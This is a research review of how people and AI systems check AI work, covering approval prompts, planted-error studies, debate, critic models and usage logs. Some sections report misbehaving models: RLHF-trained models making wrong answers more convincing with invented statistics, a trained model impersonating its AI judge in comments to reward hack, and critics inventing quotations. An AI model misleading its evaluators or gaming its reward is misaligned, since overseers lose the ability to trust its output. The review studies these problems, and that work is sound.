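Giving agents instructions piece by piece can be much worse than giving them all at once. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 coding tasks, either with complete instructions or with a simulated user who began vaguely, inspected the work, and added requirements one at a time. The simulated user was modelled on terse, exacting developers in records of real sessions. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% of the tasks with complete instructions and 27% with the simulated user, and its average cost per task rose from $5.09 to $11.80. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 48% to 25%.

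In about a third of the classified failures, the agent never carried out a requirement it had heard earlier. Another third were ordinary programming mistakes. In roughly one in eight, the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement, which was a flaw in the test.

The experiment compares gradual feedback with instructions that were complete from the start. No agent had to work from the vague request alone, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent with a vague request does better without feedback. Someone who can write complete instructions at the start should do so. In Ambig-SWE, agents that asked questions also did worse than those that started with the full description, but they did better than those given only the short one.

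*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

When people were better at the task than the AI, people and AI working together beat the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but in tasks where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. This is probably because someone who knows birds can tell when the AI has got one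 wrong, whereas someone who is nearly guessing about hotel reviews will often overrule the AI when it is right.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations showed a loss when the task was to choose between given options, and a gain when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain was small enough to be due to chance, and only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

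Most of these experiments tested a person making single decisions with an AI system's advice, so they provide little evidence about correcting an agent during a long task. They also measured average performance, which gives no extra weight to the rare disasters that many approval prompts are meant to prevent. Still, AI has improved a lot since 2023 and is now better than most people at many more tasks with a definite right answer. These results suggest that, on those tasks, a person who overrules the AI on a hunch will usually make the result worse. Planning a holiday is different, because the right answer depends on the traveller's preferences.

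## Experiments on people checking AI work unaided

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous request among routine ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and answered its approval prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the experiment was about how they answered the prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

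The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that automatically checks commands in Claude Code's auto mode, and it blocked 89% of them.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check stopped it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The classifier alone would have stopped 937 commands and let 116 through. The testers caught 6 of those 116, which would have brought the total stopped to 943. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught about 16. Whatever made a command hard for the classifier to recognise probably made it hard for people too.

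Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Habit is the obvious explanation, since the later group had seen dozens of harmless requests, but that group may also have contained more careless testers, because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't mention randomizing when the command appeared, which would have helped separate the two explanations. Even among testers who met the command early, about five in six missed it, so showing people fewer prompts might not help much.

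With this many testers, chance is a minor worry, since the margin of error runs from about 12% to 16%. It is less clear whether the result applies to real work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, while a developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a command and is more likely to know what it would delete. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Claude Code's real users approve 97% of its approval prompts, so they may not read much more closely than the testers did.

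The comparison with the automated check needs more caution, because Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands its classifier blocked in this study. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is consistent with the result, because reviewing one change you know is risky is a different task from spotting a risky one among fifty without warning.

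### Reviewers miss errors in human work too

People missed most planted errors long before AI. In the 1990s, editors of medical journals began to test their reviewers by sending them papers with deliberate mistakes. Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish. The 221 reviewers who sent back a report noticed two on average, and 16% noticed none. In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for an emergency medicine journal an invented drug trial with ten major errors. The reviewers found about a third of the errors, and two-thirds of them did not notice that the paper's results did not support its conclusions.

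Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) also tested whether training helps. They sent three papers with nine major errors each to 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, and a short course on reviewing made little difference to how many they found in the next two.

These rates, between a quarter and a third, are about twice those of Anthropic's testers. But the reviewers' only task was to find faults, and they could spend hours on it, while the testers were trying to get something else done. The rates also understate how useful the reviewers were. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing the rest, and in Baxt's study more than half of the reviewers recommended rejection. But a person who misses the one dangerous command in a session has no second chance to stop it.

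### Training that makes errors harder to see

During RLHF, a model gets many thousands of tries, so it could learn to make the errors that raters tend to miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. The researchers paid people to judge the models' work from before and after RLHF, with more money for correct judgements. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program, which they could run on tests of their own.

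RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy but made their mistakes more convincing. People accepted 47.9% of wrong programs after RLHF, up from 29.6% before. For wrong answers about the passages, the share rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Raters used the full three minutes on answers both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they weren't putting in less effort.

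The raters' comments help explain why they missed the errors. After training, the first model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The second wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that people tried. This isn't very surprising, because Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests for each program.

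The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports serious faults in the original paper's training. The software cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model was not given the passages, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. The critics repeated one of the three training runs with a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward model. They looked less closely at the programming task, where the software had cut short roughly a third of the problems, and they did not repeat the tests on people.

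Wen and colleagues argued that the missing information was realistic because a hurried rater can't read a long source either. That may be true of raters, but developers would normally let the model read the text it is asked about. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training *can* make wrong answers more convincing to people, but it does little to show that ordinary RLHF does so when a model could score just as well by answering correctly.

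Nobody seems to have repeated the human part of the experiment with a later model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closest. It found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80% and made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language more common, but it measured only the text, not whether readers believed it. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is an example from a released model, but the problem was that users liked the answers, not that they had checked them and missed an error.

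### Professionals given wrong advice

AI advice can also mislead people when nobody has trained it to persuade. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. For half the doctors, researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that those given the faulty advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

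Those averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so the effect on the other three was probably about twice as large. Part of that effect may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. The trial can't separate the two because every doctor had AI advice of some kind.

An older study of mammograms had the same limitation, but it shows that experienced radiologists are misled less by wrong suggestions, though still often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they wrongly believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when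 it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Expertise made even less difference in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When shown a wrong AI label without an explanation, tutors chose wrongly 66% of the time and online workers 76%. People who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

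In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer questions alone and then showed them an AI system's answers with sources. After seeing the AI's answers, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, and their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor's decision depended heavily on the sources. Doctors who thought that none of the sources supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 for those who thought at least one did. In Lijo's model of checking, links to sources help because they make errors quicker to find, but a source that seems to support a wrong answer can make the error harder to find. The numbers are small, though, and the doctors judged the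 sources themselves, so those already inclined to change their answer may have been readier to see support for doing so.

### More suspicion is not better judgement

Telling people to be more sceptical has a drawback, because people who reject more advice also reject more good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overruled about 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its right advice. Because most of the advice was right, overruling it was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

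The experiment also varied how the advice appeared on screen. With one design, people overruled 44% of the wrong advice and 32% of the right advice. With another, they overruled 35% and 23%. The gap was about 12 percentage points with both designs, so the design changed how much people trusted the AI but hardly changed their ability to tell when it was wrong. Similarly, Anthropic's 13.6% is hard to interpret alone, because a tester who refused a random tenth of the prompts would have stopped about 10% of the dangerous commands.

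Information about the particular case may work better than general caution. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a traffic-light colour and a score that three other AI models gave each recommendation. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The researchers tested the two cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped, although only the traffic light could help doctors identify which cases needed a second look.

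Experts don't always accept wrong output, either. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial of an AI system for lung pathology in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. By the paper's strict definition, pathologists came to harm by adopting the AI's errors in only 12 observations. That is 10% of the AI's errors, much lower than the share of wrong suggestions that misled the radiologists. It is only 0.2% of all observations, mainly because the AI was so seldom wrong. One possible reason for the difference from the radiologists is that these were the system's own mistakes, whereas Dratsch and colleagues chose theirs, and a real system's mistakes may be easier for a pathologist to recognise.

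People who can't tell whether an answer is right can say so, but AI advice seems to make them less willing to. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the advice was usually wrong. People with access to it almost stopped answering "I don't know". They felt more confident than people without it, and when they weren't rewarded for accuracy, they answered more questions but got fewer right. Some of them must therefore have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. Paying people for accuracy made them ask for advice less and admit ignorance more, but they still admitted it much less often than people who had no AI.

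Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar problem among management consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They designed a business problem that GPT-4 would probably get wrong, because the spreadsheet pointed to one answer and the interview notes to another. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used GPT-4. The GPT-4 users also finished sooner, so a manager who looked only at speed would have thought the tool was helping, as in Lijo's model of too much trust. Other consultants, who were given tasks that suited GPT-4, worked faster and did better work with it. The consultants weren't told whether their task suited GPT-4, and people doing real work aren't told this either.

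### What careful checking costs

Thorough checking takes time, and METR's trial with experienced programmers gives some idea of how much. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

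Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. Their impressions were therefore not a reliable guide to whether AI helped.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Reviewing and cleaning up the output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. That amounts to about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 of waiting in a task that took 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it. Checking therefore took substantial time, but it doesn't explain the slowdown by itself.

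These developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They were working on their own projects, which had strict standards, and a colleague would usually review the result. Anthropic's testers had none of these reasons to be careful. The contrast suggests that people check work more carefully when they know it well and will have to answer for it, although rejecting clumsy code is a different task from spotting a dangerous command.

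The models in this trial are now old. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Developers | When | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the original 16 | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

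METR considers the later results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but it can't tell from its data by how much.

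Surveys report much larger gains. Respondents to a May 2026 survey thought AI had doubled the value of their work by that March (METR, 2026). METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group it studied, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

Scientists also spend some of the time they save with AI on checking its output. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it on checking. These are the scientists' own estimates and may be unreliable, since the developers in METR's study misjudged even whether they had saved any time.

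### Learning less from the work

Checking code also takes skills that programmers have traditionally learned by writing it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how AI help affects this learning in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete short tasks with a Python library they hadn't used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the code. Everyone then took a quiz about the library without AI.

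The programmers who had used AI learned less, scoring 50% on average compared with 67% for the others. The largest gap was on questions about debugging, or working out why code fails, which is a large part of reviewing. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

One reason may be that the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. AI users who asked the assistant for explanations, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, scored much better than those who let it do everything. The researchers didn't assign people to these ways of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The quiz came right after a single session with a chat assistant, so it can't show how much a programmer would know after a year of approving an agent's work, when the agent writes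 nearly all the code and there is less reason to ask how it works.

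## Experiments on checking AI work with AI help

People who check AI work on their own miss many of its errors, so an obvious remedy is to give them an AI system that also looks for errors. That system can also be wrong, so the person has to judge its criticisms as well as the original work. Its effect on the accuracy of the final judgement seems to depend on what information the system has that the person lacks, and on whether the person checks its claims.

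### Models that write critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own summaries were harder to criticise, so it isn't clear that critics will be able to find the flaws in model output as models improve.

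McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. CriticGPT found many more of the hidden bugs than other contractors did, although the contractors typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. The assisted reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints.

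The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and reading the critique may have swayed people. People also had to read the critic's other reports, about three-quarters of the total, which led to no serious correction.

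CriticGPT could write longer critiques that caught more bugs, but these also contained more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between caught bugs and false alarms would be best for training, and they didn't test whether better reviews led to better models. Their code samples were also short, and none involved changes spread over many files.

### Debates about a hidden story

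Most early debate experiments used questions about short stories. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, describes the usual set-up. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't. They argue for different answers to a question about it and can show the judge certified quotations. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who guesses scores 50% in either format.

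Experiments on debate have had mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, debates of one or two turns didn't help human judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong AI models also helped weaker judges who couldn't read the text, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. Training the debaters could also help, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

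But in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly. Debate may therefore have worked partly because the two debaters picked out the passages that mattered. That would still be useful to someone reviewing a large pull request, who can open every file but doesn't have time to read them all.

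### People judging debates about science

Carro and colleagues analysed the answers of 507 people in five experiments on unfamiliar scientific topics. Each person chose between two statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that it only funded research into them. Some people then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, and chose again. Others questioned a single consultant. The debaters had no hidden documents, but probably knew more about the topics than the participants.

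| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 out of 100 | 57 and 73 out of 100 |

Consultancy changed more minds than debate, but in both directions about equally. It also made people much more confident without making them more accurate.

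The improvement after debate was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.028). More people in this group started out wrong than right, so accuracy would have risen a little even if people had changed their minds at random. But 19 of the 23 changes were to the right answer, compared with about 14 expected from random changes.

It is less certain that debate made people good judges. With 92 people, the margin of error around the final score of 57.6% runs from about 47% to 67%, so they may have done no better than a coin toss. Those who started with a false belief about the general topic improved from 20% to 44%, a large gain but still worse than guessing. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. Apart from the number of advocates, the formats also differed in that people could question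 the consultant but only read the debate.

The highest human score, 65.3%, came from simulated weighted voting. After the experiments, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and weighted each person's answer by their confidence. Weighted voting gave the right answer in 47 groups, compared with 45 under simple majority voting and 33 under weighted voting before the debate. Weighting therefore added a net two correct groups, and most of the gain came from the debate. When people actually discussed a debate in small groups after reading it, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose again.

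Confidence was more useful for deciding which judgements to rely on. In the pooled debate results, 61% of all judgements were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A company could use confidence ratings to decide which cases need a second reviewer, although about a quarter of the confident judgements were still wrong.

The same debates helped AI judges less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models still ended up much more accurate than the human judges. They already knew many of the facts, so the debates had fewer wrong answers to correct and could mislead them on more questions. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed models to start with false beliefs in half the cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro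 then gained about 10 percentage points from debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve.

### Debates about disputed claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had firm views. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half sceptical, judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds.

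Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of this difference came from people with mainstream beliefs, who finished at 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. Sceptics improved in both formats, to 69.0% after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, and the gap between those two scores may be due to chance. Each format had 448 sessions, but the same people judged many claims, so the results are less certain than if each session had had a different judge.

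In the consultancy sessions, a single adviser often swayed the judges. When the consultant argued for the right answer, 75% of the judges who started out wrong changed their minds. When it argued for the wrong answer, 51% of those who started out right changed theirs. Across all the sessions, judges ended up right 84% of the time with a truthful consultant and 37% of the time with a misleading one.

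These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a single adviser must be right to help people as much as debate does. If a consultant argues for the truth in a share t of cases, people should be right in about 37% + 47% × t of them, which equals the 70% they achieved with debate when t is about 0.7. An AI system that is right more often than that might help people more as a lone adviser than as one of two debaters. The dermatology doctors, for example, corrected far more answers than they made wrong after seeing advice from a single, usually accurate system. The case for debate is stronger when nobody knows how far to trust the adviser, or when the adviser may have a reason to mislead.

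### From lay judges to expert reviewers

Neither experiment resembles an expert's review of a long piece of work. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words, so a whole debate was at most about 600 words long and took two or three minutes to read. The judges also knew that exactly one of two statements was true, whereas someone reviewing a change to forty files has no such pair to choose between. The debaters would first have to find the part of the change worth arguing about, and the reviewer would have to trust that they hadn't overlooked a more serious problem.

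Experts also know more than lay judges, which could make debate more or less useful to them. They can recognise false technical claims that would fool a beginner and test them by running the code, but they have less to learn from the debaters. In Carro and colleagues' data, people who were less confident beforehand gained slightly more from debate, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The CriticGPT experiment is closer to professional review because its participants were experienced programmers, and AI help clearly made their reviews more thorough.

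### When a weaker AI judges a stronger one

Experiments in which AI models play every part are cheaper and can use harder problems. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also dropped the artificial rule that a consultant must sometimes defend an answer it doesn't believe. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. The same model then acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree, and a weaker model, the judge, decided whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only from the model that wrote the solution, without a critic.

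Debate helped in three of the five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. A later update by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), reports that in the three successful pairings the judge was 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The gains were smaller on mathematics problems, at 2.5 and 5 points in two pairings, with no clear gain in a third.

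Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions that they would otherwise have accepted. Accepting a wrong solution is probably the more harmful kind of mistake in training, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to give more of them.

Two things set the successful pairings in the original experiment apart. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge was OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those made without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those made with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised the critic's argument instead, which looks much like automation bias in people. This explanation of why some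 pairings succeeded is tentative because there were only five pairings.

Even the judges that benefited relied heavily on the critic. In one successful pairing, the judge's recall (the share of a given kind of case that it identified) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from question difficulty, since critics tend to be wrong about hard questions. But Elasky and colleagues think much of the judges' improvement probably comes from rubber-stamping a better critic. If so, the judge adds little protection against a critic that makes mistakes or lies.

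Rebuttals made no difference either. A judge that saw the solution and one critique did as well as a judge that saw the full exchange. The debate theorems rely on long exchanges to narrow disputes that are too big for the judge to check, whereas these judges could read the whole solution. A reader of the update objected that a critic free to agree isn't really a debater, and that the experiment tests an AI grader with an assistant. That description is fair, but an assistant that makes one good objection may be enough for someone who only wants fewer wrong answers.

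The judge's task also becomes harder as the gap in ability between the judge and the system being checked widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this gap on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of games. They estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time across a 400-point gap, and less often with even stronger systems. The estimate allows for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. It is a projection from curves fitted to the results of games between models, not a measured success rate.

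### Training against a weaker judge

The debaters in those experiments didn't learn from the judge's verdicts. A model that does may learn to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get high scores without doing what the developers wanted.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this with two of Google's Gemini models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is like RLHF, but uses AI feedback instead of human ratings.) They trained the stronger model on competition-style mathematics problems, using the weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Except in one comparison run, they used the correct answers only to measure progress.

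Without a critic, the model's answers improved at first and then got worse, while the judge's scores kept rising. The model had learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it did this almost every time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, a critic read each solution and received a higher reward the less the judge believed the solution. The same model learned to write solutions and criticize them at the same time. The judge stayed accurate for much longer than it did without a critic, and the solutions stayed close to their best level instead of getting worse. At its peak, the model solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the right answers, so debate closed about 45% of the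 gap. Avoiding the later decline matters more than the higher peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic had to keep its objections within a limit of 50 to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge tended to believe long arguments. Even with the limit, the critic rarely conceded late in training, despite instructions to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more accurate, so rebuttals can be useful in training even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

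Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with that of another team, which trained a less capable model on easier mathematics problems. That team's solutions also became more accurate, but its critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to such exploitation by default unless developers restrict the players. They could tell that their own restriction, a word limit, worked because they had the right answers to compare with. For tasks without known answers, such as judging a research plan, developers would have to hope that restrictions tested on mathematics still work.

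Weak-to-strong training trains a stronger model on a weaker model's judgements, without any debate. Researchers hope the stronger model will learn what its supervisor is trying to teach without copying its mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the performance of GPT-3.5 when the training encouraged it to trust its own confident answers over its supervisor's. Elasky and colleagues take this as evidence that weak supervision can work in principle. Later work has tried to make the supervisor's task easier. For example, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained models to write solutions that a small model could check. A person still can't tell from any of this whether a particular answer is right, and a strong enough model might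 also learn to predict its supervisor's mistakes.

### A hundred planted errors

AI systems can also review work on their own, with people reading their reports. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. His first set of errors was too easy to find, so he made them subtler, often by deleting something. For example, he removed the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

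The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. All the systems together found 93. The *BMJ*'s reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors in the papers they reviewed, but those were different errors, and Litvak didn't test any people. In a similar study he cites, which covered eight other subject areas, the best set-up found 71.6% of the errors.

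Using different models helped more than using one model repeatedly. Running the same model three times found no more errors than running it once, while the general-purpose models together found 91 of the 100. However, the systems missed some of the same errors. If each had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have found all 100 together.

High catch rates came with many comments to read. GPT-5.5 found about seven planted errors per paper, but it made 512 comments in total, or about 51 per paper. The 11 systems in Litvak's ranking together made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, many of which must have repeated one another. Some of the comments that didn't match planted errors may have identified real flaws in the original papers, and some were probably false alarms, but Litvak didn't measure how many. An editor using all 11 systems would have to sort through these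 comments or trust another AI system to do it. Litvak himself used an AI model to decide which comments matched the planted errors and checked only a few of its decisions.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Omissions are harder to notice than wrong numbers because a reviewer has to know what should be there. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statements about preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before they collect data, and the assurance that the paper reported every measure and every exclusion. None of the systems pointed out that these were missing, though without them readers can't tell whether the researchers ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

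## Usage records of how people supervise AI agents

Usage logs record what people approve, refuse and interrupt while working on their own projects. This avoids two problems with experiments, in which participants know they are being studied and seldom have to live with the results of the work. Anthropic published three sets of figures from such logs between February and August 2026, mainly from Claude Code, where it can follow a session from start to finish.

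### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted, a period the paper calls a turn. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The longest turns grew steadily longer, with no jump when new models came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that heavy users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks. The longest turns then shortened somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, so their length also depends on who is using the product. A long turn doesn't always mean a long feedback distance, because the user may be watching the whole time.

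As people gained experience, they let the agent act without any approval prompts more often, from about 20% of sessions among those with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those who had reached 750. But they also interrupted the agent more often, from about 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. For example, if an agent is about to edit the wrong file, a new user might refuse at the approval prompt. An experienced user who has turned the prompts off might notice the wrong file name on the screen and press Escape. Both users catch the mistake, but only the experienced user interrupts the agent.

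That is probably part of the explanation, but an interruption isn't always a sign of careful supervision. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. They may also have disliked prompts from the start, because Anthropic counted only people who had signed up in the previous five months, so anyone with 750 sessions was keen enough to have averaged about five a day.

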